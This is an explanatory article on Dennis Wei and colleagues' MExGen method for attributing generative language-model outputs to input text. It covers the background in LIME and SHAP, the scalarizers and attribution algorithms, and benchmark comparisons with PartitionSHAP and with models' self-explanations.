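# Dennis Wei's research on explaining the outputs of generative language models

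## The problem of tracing generated text to its source

Dennis Wei, a researcher at IBM, studies how to explain what machine-learning models do. In some of his recent work, he and his colleagues try to identify which parts of a document caused a language model to write what it did about it.

News summaries are one case where tracing generated text to its source is useful. In August 2015, a skull was found beside the M54 motorway in Telford, England, and police who searched the spot found more bones, as HuffPost UK reported in *More Remains Found After Skull Discovered By M54 Slip Road* (2015). The first example in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), appears to involve the same discovery. They had a language model summarize a news article, then shaded the article's phrases according to how much each had mattered to the summary.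 The important phrases included "further skeletal remains", which the model had closely paraphrased, and "M54", which it had changed to "motorway".

Sometimes it is unclear whether a summary is based on the article at all. The preprint of the same paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues' *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), reproduces a summary about the papers of the travel writer Patrick Leigh Fermor, whom the model described as "one of Scotland's most famous writers". The National Library of Scotland, which holds the papers, records in its inventory, *Sir Patrick Leigh Fermor Archive* (2014), that he was born and educated in England. The researchers had picked this example for a survey in which they tried to avoid obvious errors. Somebody checking the summary would want to know which words of the article, if any, led the model to connect him with Scotland.

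Input attribution is one way to look for an answer. It scores each part of an input for its influence on the model's output. Each scored part is called a unit and can be a paragraph, sentence, phrase or word. The text the model works from, here the article, is called the context. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have more serious uses in mind than news: model-written meeting minutes that people use to make decisions, key points from legal documents, and answers to doctors' questions.

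### Wei and the MExGen project

Wei earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006, and a doctorate in electrical engineering there in 2011, working on signal processing. After a postdoctoral position at the University of Michigan, he joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, where his interests include interpretable machine learning, fairness and causal inference. In 2018 he co-won the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO.

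He also co-authored AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit introduced in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019). It contains eight explanation algorithms and two metrics for judging explanations. Its demonstration case is credit approval, in which a model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a label or a number. Explanation research at the time typically dealt with models of this kind.

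MExGen, short for Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models, extends this kind of explanation to models that generate text. Wei is its equal first author with Lucas Monteiro Paes, who was then at Harvard University and has since moved to Apple. The preprint came out in March 2024, and a revised version appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). For the revision, the team tested more models and, at a reviewer's suggestion, compared MExGen with models' own accounts of what they had relied on. *ICX360*, a paper by Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) that came out in November, describes the toolkit that contains MExGen. Wei led the toolkit project jointly with Ronny Luss, also of IBM, and the company distributes the code under an open-source licence.

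### Attribution for a classifier

MExGen builds on two methods that researchers designed with simpler models in mind. Both are easiest to follow on a classifier, a model that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes and returns a probability for each. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but the words behind one of its decisions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, so its accuracy didn't show how well it would classify other text.

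Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the quirk with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME needs no knowledge of the classifier's workings. It makes a large number of perturbations, which are changed copies of the input; in this case each copy lacks a random selection of the post's words. The classifier returns a probability for every copy. LIME then fits a linear model to the results, a formula in which each word still present contributes a fixed amount:

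f(copy) ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here f is the classifier's probability for the class in question, d is the number of words, and each z is 1 if the word is in the copy and 0 if it has been removed. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w that minimize the squared errors, counting errors more heavily on copies close to the original post. These weights are the explanation, and a large positive weight on "Posting" means that the probability of "Atheism" tends to fall when that word is removed. LIME also caps the number of words that may have a weight, because readers can't take in hundreds of them.

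How much closeness should count is a matter of judgement in LIME, and a different choice gives different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice and found it in cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), takes the change in the model's output when a unit joins the input, and averages that change over all the combinations of other units that might already be there. For M units the score of unit i is

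φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units, |S| is the number of units in the set, and the fraction with the factorials is the weight that the set gets in the average.

A two-word review shows how the method works. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4, and an empty review 0.5. Adding "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if the review is empty and by +0.6 if it already contains "bad", so "not" scores the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives "bad" a score of −0.05. The two scores add up to 0.2, which is the difference between the probabilities for the full review and the empty one.

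That exact sum is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee required. The other two are that a missing unit scores zero and that a unit's score never drops when the model changes to depend on it more. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three among methods that explain an output as a sum of separate effects. LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy all three, but its regression yields Shapley values with another weighting of the copies.

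The number of combinations doubles with every added unit. Ten units make 1,024 combinations and thirty make more than a billion, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations, such as sampling some of the combinations.

### Why generated text is harder

LIME and SHAP both need a number from the model each time the input changes. A classifier provides that number, but a summariser returns another piece of text. If a sentence is removed from the M54 article, the model might write that police have found more bones near a motorway, in different words from before. Neither method includes a way to measure how much of the first summary is preserved in the new one.

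A language model computes probabilities as it generates text, though not everyone can access them. The model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one token joins the text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since a product of many fractions soon becomes tiny, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.36. The log probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, with a total of −1.02. A log probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text.

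An investigator can use these figures to measure how probable the original summary would be if the article lacked its fourth sentence, which is more useful than looking at the model's new wording. The original summary is the target output, meaning the text to explain. If its log probability drops a lot, the fourth sentence mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that when the output is a single token, this is the log probability that people already use to explain text classifiers, so explaining a classifier is a special case.

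Many language models are available only through services that return text. Wei and colleagues sort explanation methods by how much access they need. The lowest level is text-only access, which they call "truly black-box". At the next level, "dark-grey-box", the user also gets the probabilities or the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes them. White-box methods use the model's internals. Some use gradients, which measure how strongly an output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each input token. Others use attention scores, which the model computes between output and input tokens.

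Access to the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens may not be enough, because deleting part of an article can make the original wording so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to scores for the entire vocabulary. In their own experiments, however, the IBM service they used for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3 returned only text, and they could not reliably get log probabilities from DeepSeek-V3. Without probabilities, the only option is to have the model generate a new output for each perturbation and measure how similar it is to the target output. MExGen can work with probabilities or with text alone, using functions called scalarizers.

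One could also explain the output one token at a time, since choosing each token is a classification over the vocabulary. The SHAP software library does this, but the result is hard to use. A 25-token summary of an 800-token article comes with 20,000 scores, many of them for fragments of words, and none of them is about the summary as a whole.

Longer inputs take more computation to explain because more units call for more perturbations, and each perturbation requires a call to the model. This hardly mattered for the models of 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues could use 5,000 perturbations to explain a prediction by a random forest, a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Using as many perturbations to explain a large language model's summary of a 600-word article would take much longer. LIME removes about half the words on average, so the model would have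 to read some 1.5 million words, and with text-only access it would also have to write 5,000 new summaries. At one second per call, this would take 83 minutes if the calls were made one after another, and a commercial service would charge for all of them. Computing exact Shapley values for the same article would be infeasible, even at the level of whole sentences. MExGen limits the number of calls by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones.

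### Local and post hoc explanation

An attribution of this kind is local: it concerns one output. "M54" weighed heavily in one summary, but that is no reason to expect road names to weigh heavily in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal to a classifier in general but not at all to a particular prediction, or the reverse.

The explanation is also post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has generated its output. People can read some models directly, such as short decision trees, but not large language models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations "do not fully characterize how models generate output". If removing a sentence from the source text changes the summary, that sentence made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show how the model got from the sentence to the summary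 or which of its internal components took part.

Research on that matter is called mechanistic interpretability and requires access to the model's internals. Wei and colleagues left it out of ICX360, which explains outputs only in terms of the input, but Wei has pursued it elsewhere. The ACL's online archive lists two 2026 papers on the subject under the name Dennis Wei. One is on tracing the joint effect of several components, and the other is on CircuitLasso, a method that requires less computation to find the circuits of internal features through which a model produces its behaviour.

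## How MExGen scores the parts of an input

MExGen starts with an input and the text that a language model generated from it. It splits the input into units, makes copies with some of the units missing, and runs the model on each copy. A scalarizer turns each result into a number that measures how well the original output is preserved, and an attribution algorithm uses these numbers to score each unit. MExGen then divides the highest-scoring units into smaller ones and repeats the process.

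IBM's *MExGen Quick Start* runs the first round on the M54 article, which has eight sentences. DistilBART, a small summarization model, had reduced the article to one sentence about police finding more remains after the skull was discovered. The sentence that contains "further skeletal remains" scored 0.63, and the one that places the skull beside the M54 scored 0.51. The other six each scored about 0.03 or less.

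### Splitting the input

Some inputs come in parts, such as paragraphs or retrieved documents, and these can serve as the largest units. MExGen uses spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to divide the text further into sentences and words.

To split text into phrases, MExGen uses a dependency parse from spaCy, a tree in which every word is attached to the word it depends on, usually with the main verb at the root. Starting from the root, MExGen makes each branch of at most ten spaCy tokens (roughly words), not counting punctuation, into a phrase and breaks up longer branches in the same way. This leaves a lot of fragments, so a second pass puts noun phrases back together and joins some single words to a neighbour, for instance "to" with "the store".

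IBM's *MExGen for Summarization* shows the opening sentence of a news article about the clothing company Inditex split into five phrases: the subject ("The world's biggest clothing retailer"), the verb ("posted"), the earnings, the period, and the rise from the year before.

MExGen doesn't score punctuation, standing instructions to the model or template wording such as "Context:", all of which it keeps in every copy of the input. In question answering, it also keeps the question and scores only the passage that the model answers from. IBM's software lists these fixed parts with a placeholder score of zero. The question does affect the answer, but MExGen doesn't measure by how much.

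Monteiro Paes and colleagues perturb a unit by dropping it, which can leave an ungrammatical sentence. They also tried filling the gaps with plausible words from BERT, a model that predicts missing words, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

### Turning the result into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can use the Log Prob scalarizer. This is the average log probability of the target output's tokens when the model reads a perturbed copy:

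S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the copy, and the sum runs over the ℓ tokens of the target output. Each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens of that output. Dividing by ℓ keeps long outputs from getting lower values just because of their length.

The three-token passage from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, has an S of −0.34. If removing a sentence cuts the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, S falls to −0.88, a drop of 0.54. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use log probabilities partly because they tend to respond more linearly to changes in the input than probabilities do. This suits C-LIME because it fits a linear model.

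The formula needs a log probability for every token of the target output. A list of only the most likely tokens may omit some of those tokens, especially when an important sentence is missing from the input. Access to the whole vocabulary avoids the problem, though it is more than the formula requires. For IBM's Granite-3.3 model, the team placed the target output at the end of the input text, then set the service to generate nothing and return the log probabilities of the text it had been given.

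For text-only access, the team tried five scalarizers, which compare the new output for each copy with the target output:

- Sim converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.
- BERT, short for BERTScore, makes an embedding for every token in its surroundings, matches the tokens of the two texts by similarity, and computes an overall degree of match.
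- BART, short for BARTScore, feeds the new output to a second language model and computes how probable the target output would be as that model's response. This is the Log Prob formula with the new output in place of x and a different model doing the calculation.
- SUMM does nearly the same with a summarization model, using log-odds in place of log probabilities.
- Log NLI relies on a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, and takes the log-odds that it does.

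SUMM is based on a method in the SHAP library. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* mentions using a text similarity model to approximate the log-odds when a service returns only text, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out the details from the library's code. In their experiments, BART and SUMM both used DistilBART, so the two should give similar scores.

For Log NLI, the experiments tested implication in both directions. "Police found bones near a motorway" implies "police found bones", but not the reverse. Using both directions penalizes a new output for losing details as well as for adding them. It also makes Log NLI require the most compute of the five, while Sim requires the least. The helper models have at most 1.5 billion parameters each, so the model under study still accounts for most of the computation.

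The choice of scalarizer can change which sentence scores highest. In the Inditex example, the summary being explained was that the owner of Zara and Massimo Dutti had made much higher profits, helped by sales. The sentence about earnings scored highest with BERT, BART and SUMM. With Sim, the top sentence was about the chairman and new online stores. With Log NLI, it was an analyst's remark that the company might not have to open as many shops, though it is hard to see how that remark could have produced the summary. IBM scaled the five sets of scores to a common maximum and added them up before choosing which sentences to divide.

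### Three ways to compute the scores

MExGen can use any of three attribution algorithms. The number of queries each one needs grows only in proportion to the number of units, which is not true of exact Shapley values.

LOO, the simplest method, removes one unit at a time, so scoring d units takes d perturbations plus one run on the intact input. A unit's score is S(intact input) − S(input without the unit). In the three-token example, the removed sentence would score 0.54. A negative score means that removing the unit makes the target output more likely.

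C-LIME also removes units in small groups. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the results, by looking for the weights w that minimize

Σ π(z) × (w·z − S(x))² + λR(w)

where the sum runs over the copies, z marks the units that a copy still has, w·z adds up their weights, and π(z) sets how much each copy counts. R is a penalty that LIME-style methods can use to keep most weights at zero, and λ is its strength. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the penalty out, because they wanted a score for every unit in order to rank them all.

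C-LIME differs from LIME in two main ways. It makes five or ten copies per unit, while LIME by default makes thousands regardless of the length of the text. It also removes at most two or three units at a time, while LIME may remove any number. With so few copies to learn from, the team wanted them to stay close to the original input, and cited earlier work in which this improved fidelity. C-LIME also weights the copies differently. All the copies with one missing unit together count as much as all those with two missing, and the intact input alone counts as much as either group.

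L-SHAP comes from Chen, Song and colleagues' *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), which starts from the idea that distant words have little influence on how much a given word matters. To score a unit, the algorithm therefore removes only that unit and some of its neighbours, up to M on each side. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added a limit, K, on how many neighbours may be missing at once. The score of unit s is

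[1 / (K + 1)] × Σ [S(without A) − S(without A and s)] / C(n, |A|)

where n is the number of neighbours, A is any set of at most K of them, and C(n, |A|) is the number of sets of that size. In other words, L-SHAP measures how far S falls when s goes missing, given that certain neighbours are already gone. It averages the falls over all sets of the same size, then averages over the sizes.

With M = 1 and K = 2, if a unit has a neighbour on each side, the algorithm can remove neither neighbour, either one, or both. These four cases get weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the Shapley weights for three players, so the score is the unit's exact Shapley value within a window of three units, with the rest of the text unchanged. With M = 2 and K = 2, the score is only an approximation because the algorithm never removes three or four neighbours together.

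The original L-SHAP needs about 16 evaluations per unit when M = 2. With K = 2, the number of different versions of the input, including the intact one, is 9d − 21 for d units, where d is at least 4. IBM's logs contain 132 versions for the 17 sentences of the Inditex article, which matches this formula. With M = 1, the number falls to 4d − 4.

The team used cheaper settings for the larger models, where each query costs more. Flan-T5-Large and Llama-3 were the models for question answering.

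| Setting | DistilBART, Flan-T5-Large | Flan-UL2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-V3, Granite-3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for whole sentences | LOO, C-LIME or L-SHAP | LOO only |
| C-LIME: perturbations per unit | 10 | about 5 |
| C-LIME: most units removed at once | 3 (2 for sentences in question answering) | 2 |
| L-SHAP: neighbours on each side (M) | 2 | 1 |
| L-SHAP: most neighbours removed (K) | 2 | 2 |
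| Sentences divided, summarization | up to 3, if above a threshold | top quarter, at least 1 |
| Sentences divided, question answering | 1 | 1 |

By default, the released software uses ten perturbations per unit and at most two missing units for C-LIME, and M = 2 and K = 2 for L-SHAP, according to IBM's *API reference*.

### Dividing the important units

After scoring the sentences, MExGen decides which of them to divide. As an invented example, take an article with four sentences, A to D, whose LOO scores are 0.05, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.00. MExGen first puts the scores on a scale from −1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

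ψ = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1

This gives about −0.86, 1, −0.43 and −1. MExGen divides at most k units, and only those whose ψ reaches a threshold. With k = 3 and a threshold of 1/3, a sentence's score has to be at least two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. A and C are among the top three but are below the threshold, so MExGen divides only B.

If B splits into three phrases, the next round has six units: the three phrases and the whole sentences A, C and D. C-LIME may make ten perturbations per unit, so its limit here is 60, compared with thousands for LIME's default. It can use at most 41, because there are only 41 ways to remove one, two or three units out of six.

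The team used these values of k and the threshold for DistilBART with LOO or C-LIME. In the M54 article, these values would select only the two leading sentences.

Because the scale is relative, the highest-scoring sentence always gets a ψ of 1, even if removing it barely changed the output. MExGen still divides that sentence into phrases and ranks them. To tell whether a summary depends on the article at all, a reader has to look at the size of the raw scores as well as the ranking.

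IBM's *MExGen for Question Answering* gives example scores for both rounds. Flan-T5-Large was asked to name the 2003 film starring Beyoncé, using a passage from which IBM had deleted the title. It answered "musical comedy". Using L-SHAP and Log Prob, MExGen gave 5.44 to the sentence that describes the film and between −0.31 and 0.05 to the other five. It then split the highest-scoring sentence into words. "Comedy" scored 3.00, "musical" 2.66 and "2003" 1.78, while "Lilly", the name of Beyoncé's character, scored −0.63. The scores identify where the model got its answer, even though the answer is unhelpful.

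The first round took 33 evaluations for six sentences, and the second took 249 for 25 words and five sentences. The passage has about 140 words, so scoring every word from the start would have taken more than 1,200 evaluations.

A second round can also change how one interprets the scores from the first. In the Inditex article, the sentence about the chairman and online stores had the second-highest combined score. Once MExGen had divided it, "had expanded its online stores" scored only 0.11 with BERT, on a scale where the top phrase gets 1, while "How Zara's founder became" scored 0.66. Both the second phrase and the summary mention Zara. The phrase appears to belong to a headline in the middle of the article, which spaCy had attached to the next sentence.

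The two rounds aren't fully comparable, however, because the target output changed between them. The first round's summary ended with "helped by a surge in sales", while the second's stopped at the rise in profits. Splitting the article may have slightly altered its spacing, which can be enough to change a model's wording. Using the same target output in both rounds would avoid this problem.

### Where the scoring can fail

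If an article states in two places that the skull lay beside the M54, the model can still take the fact from one sentence when the other is removed. Both sentences may therefore score near zero under LOO, even though the summary depends on the pair, and MExGen would then probably not divide either one. This problem is most likely with the larger models, because MExGen used only LOO to choose which of their sentences to divide.

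The other algorithms help only in part. C-LIME makes some copies that lack both sentences, but in a long article these are a small share of the total. With DistilBART's settings, L-SHAP gives each sentence a quarter of their joint effect if the two are in the middle of an article and no more than two sentences apart, and nothing else affects the output. If they are further apart, L-SHAP doesn't remove either one when it scores the other, so both score zero.

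The second source can also be the model's own memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming manual passage that correctly supports an answer. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score. They tested four other attribution methods, most of which also work by removing text, on models before and after further training on relevant documents. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings from before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where identical rankings would score about 1.

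Such a low score is correct if one wants to know whether the passage changed the output. But someone checking an answer usually wants to find the text that supports it, and may wrongly discard the passage because of its score.

Because MExGen divides only the highest-scoring sentences, it can miss phrases that affect the output. A sentence might contain one phrase that makes the target output more likely and another that makes it less likely by the same amount. The sentence as a whole would score about zero, so MExGen would never score the two phrases separately.

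This matters less if a large unit's score is close to the sum of its parts' scores. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) tested this for paragraphs and sentences, using LOO on HotpotQA questions. The paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores, which is good evidence for going from paragraphs to sentences. MExGen's experiments went from sentences to phrases or words, which depend on one another more closely. In IBM's Beyoncé example, the scores of the words in the leading sentence add up to about 9.4, while the sentence itself scores 5.44. This is a single case, and it uses L-SHAP rather than LOO, but it suggests that *AttriBoT*'s result may not hold inside a sentence.

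## What the tests of MExGen found

If MExGen's scores are right, removing the highest-scoring parts of an article should change a model's summary more than removing other parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this on eight combinations of model and dataset, and MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, the main competing method, on seven of them. They also compared MExGen with models' explanations of their own summaries and asked 88 people which explanations seemed most faithful.

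### How the automated test works

The test removes the top-ranked unit from the input, then the top two, then the top three, and each time measures how far a scalarizer's value has fallen. A perturbation curve plots that fall against the percentage of tokens removed. A steep early rise means the ranking put influential text first.

Because units differ in length, the team divided each score by the unit's number of tokens before ranking. For example, a five-token phrase that scores 0.2 (0.04 per token) would be removed before a 30-token sentence that scores 0.6 (0.02 per token). The team removed units in this order until at least 20% of the tokens were gone.

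AUPC is the area under this curve from 0 to 20%, averaged over many inputs. Dividing it by 20 gives the curve's average height. On XSUM, a collection of news articles, C-LIME's AUPC for DistilBART was 13.6, an average fall of 0.68 in Log Prob. This makes the tokens of the original summary about half as likely on average (geometric mean). PartitionSHAP's AUPC was 9.4, which makes them about 63% as likely as before.

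An AUPC is useful for comparing explanation methods on one model, but not for comparing models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give the example of two weighted sums of four inputs. The first has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are perfect explanations, since they state exactly what each input contributes. But when the inputs are removed in order of weight, largest first, the average fall in the output is 0.75 for the first sum and 0.90 for the second, which depends mostly on one input. In experiments on text classifiers, correcting for such differences generally changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the explanation methods.

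For summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used XSUM and a second news collection, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM). DistilBART (306 million parameters) summarized the first 1,000 test articles in each, while Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion) summarized the first 500. For question answering, Flan-T5-Large and Llama-3 answered 1,000 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The team chose the questions at random because the first 1,000 weren't varied enough.

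PartitionSHAP gives each span of input text a separate score for every output token, so the team added these up to get one score per span. The team also compared MExGen with CaptumLIME, a version of LIME from the Captum software library, and gave it the same units as MExGen. They allowed PartitionSHAP and CaptumLIME about as many calls to the model as C-LIME or L-SHAP made over both rounds of scoring, whichever was more.

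The team also chose the scalarizer for grading to suit the competing methods. They used Log Prob for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, which returned only text, they used SUMM, in keeping with PartitionSHAP. In the main comparison, MExGen computed its scores with the same scalarizer used to grade them.

### Choosing a scalarizer

Users with text-only access need a substitute for Log Prob. The other scalarizers' rankings agree only moderately with Log Prob's, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe some of them as producing explanations close to Log Prob's. For DistilBART on XSUM, with C-LIME, the rank correlation with Log Prob was 0.58 for both BERT and Sim, 0.55 for Log NLI, 0.46 for SUMM and 0.43 for BART, where 1 would mean an identical order. For Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, with L-SHAP, all five correlations were between 0.44 and 0.47.

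Their description fits the scores better than the rankings. The cosine similarity between the scores reached 0.72 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Large scores dominate cosine similarity, while rank correlation also depends on the order of units that hardly matter. The text-only scalarizers may therefore give high scores to many of the same units as Log Prob but rank the rest differently.

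Some of MExGen's scalarizers, the functions that convert text outputs into numbers, are nearly interchangeable. For DistilBART on XSUM, the rank correlation was 0.95 between BART and SUMM and 0.91 between BERT and Sim, so the team suggests that one from each pair may be enough.

The team also used each scalarizer to evaluate the rankings produced with the others. A ranking generally scored best when the same scalarizer was used to produce and evaluate it, but Log Prob's rankings scored well under every scalarizer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore recommend Log Prob when the probabilities are available. Among the scalarizers that don't need them, BERT came closest to Log Prob on XSUM, ahead of SUMM. On SQuAD with L-SHAP, BERT's and SUMM's rankings were equally close to Log Prob's.

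### Comparison with PartitionSHAP and LIME

The AUPCs for all eight combinations are below. Higher is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | LOO | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3 | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
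| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3 | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3 | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen's lead varied a lot. C-LIME's AUPC was about 45% higher than PartitionSHAP's for DistilBART on XSUM and for Llama-3 on SQuAD, but only 7% higher for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD.

PartitionSHAP scored higher than MExGen on Flan-UL2's summaries of CNN/DM articles, 33.2 to 32.1, but MExGen's curves were higher for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up because it hides larger parts of the input at once when computing its scores, which may help it find bigger changes after a lot of text has been removed. The curves also cross for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, after 8% to 13% of the tokens. The early part of the curve is more relevant for a reader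 who wants to know which few phrases mattered most.

The close results may not be stable. In the 2024 preprint by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, C-LIME led by 31.7 to 30.7 on the combination it later lost. PartitionSHAP's AUPC for Flan-UL2 on XSUM fell from 20.0 in the preprint to 13.7 in the revised paper. The published AUPCs have no margins of error, although the plotted curves do, so a gap of about a point is weak evidence that one method is better.

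LOO did surprisingly well for such a simple method. Its AUPC was within about 4% of C-LIME's in every row, and for Llama-3 on XSUM, LOO scored 22.1 and C-LIME 22.4. C-LIME needs five or ten times as many perturbations as LOO for the same units. L-SHAP had its largest advantage over LOO for DistilBART on CNN/DM, where it scored 14.7 and LOO scored 13.2.

Most of MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP therefore seems to come from features its three versions share, such as using units that follow the grammar, splitting the highest-scoring sentences into smaller units, and removing only a few units at a time. With the larger models, the versions also start from the same LOO scores.

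Comparing C-LIME with CaptumLIME isolates the effect of the algorithm better, since both used the same units, scalarizer and number of calls. C-LIME's curve was clearly higher. However, the team had CaptumLIME results only with DistilBART on XSUM. CaptumLIME doesn't work with text-only access or support Flan-T5-Large.

### Comparison with self-explanation

Asking the model which parts of the article it used would take much less computation than running MExGen. To test this approach, Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 and Granite-3.3 their own summaries along with the articles, divided into the same units as for MExGen, with each unit numbered. They asked the models to list the most important 30% of the units, in order. The table gives the resulting AUPCs. The researchers used the same scalarizer to produce MExGen's scores and to evaluate both methods.

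| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | Self-explanation | LOO | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log Prob | 9.5 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BART | 12.4 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 10.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | Log Prob | 7.1 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | BART | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
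| CNN/DM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 14.1 |

MExGen's advantage depends heavily on the scalarizer. With the Log Prob scalarizer, C-LIME's AUPC for Granite-3.3 on XSUM was double that of self-explanation, but with BART it was only 24% higher. For DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, C-LIME scored 14.1 and self-explanation 13.5, while LOO tied with self-explanation.

The models only had to list numbers in order of importance, which was probably easier than assigning a score to every unit, as MExGen does. But the prompt didn't mention length, and a ranking does better on the curve if it puts short, influential units first. Unlike the models, MExGen also had direct measurements from the grading scalarizer.

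The experiment covers only two models, Granite-3.3 and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched MExGen on one of the two datasets, so MExGen's lead may not hold for the stronger models released since.

### Whether the test favours MExGen

MExGen and the perturbation curve both delete text and measure the effect, and in the main comparisons they use the same scalarizer. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to tests of this kind because the test is itself an attribution method. If it deletes only one token, it is the same as leave-one-out (LOO). A good result may then mean that the two methods are similar rather than that the explanation is faithful.

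They demonstrated the problem on a sentiment classifier by changing how the test altered words. When the test deleted words, LOO did best, with an average fall in probability of 0.54, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for two other methods. When the test replaced words with likely substitutes from a language model, Marg did best, and it also relies on likely substitutes. HEDGE, which covers words with padding, did best when the test also used padding.

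PartitionSHAP may have been at this kind of disadvantage. SHAP replaces hidden text with a placeholder by default, and its summarization example for text-only access uses an ellipsis. Monteiro Paes and colleagues kept the library's default settings, so PartitionSHAP apparently based its scores on text with placeholders. The researchers then tested those scores by deleting text, which is also how MExGen computes its scores.

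The team's best reply is an experiment in which C-LIME used a different scalarizer from the one used to evaluate it. C-LIME with BERT could still beat PartitionSHAP when Log Prob was used for evaluation, both for DistilBART on XSUM and for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. This is a good result because PartitionSHAP was using the equivalent of Log Prob, while C-LIME was using only the model's text. In a third case, Llama-3 on CNN/DM, the two scalarizers were BART and SUMM, which are too similar for the mismatch to mean much. But C-LIME and the evaluation both used deletion in all three cases, so the experiment answers only the part of the objection about scalarizers.

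A method that deletes text, as the test does, won't necessarily score well. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested five methods on a sentiment classifier by deleting words until none were left. LIME came first, with an average fall of 0.68, and LOO came fourth, with 0.51. LIME often removes many words at once, so it may benefit when the test does too. C-LIME removes at most two or three units at once, and the MExGen test stops at about 20% of the tokens. The amount of text a test deletes can also favour one method over another.

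Zhou and Shah also used a computer to search for word rankings that did as well as possible on a combination of two tests, one that deletes important words and one that adds them back. These rankings also did well on average on several other measures, and were competitive in tests where the right answer was known. Rankings chosen using a poor test should do badly by other standards, so this is some reassurance about deletion tests in general, though it comes from one classifier and sentences of about 19 words.

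Deletion can also damage a text in ways that have little to do with the information removed. Edin and colleagues note that critics of these tests worry that a model may be reacting to unusual input. The MExGen comparisons don't include a random ranking, which would give some idea of how far the scalarizer's value falls when any 20% of an article is missing.

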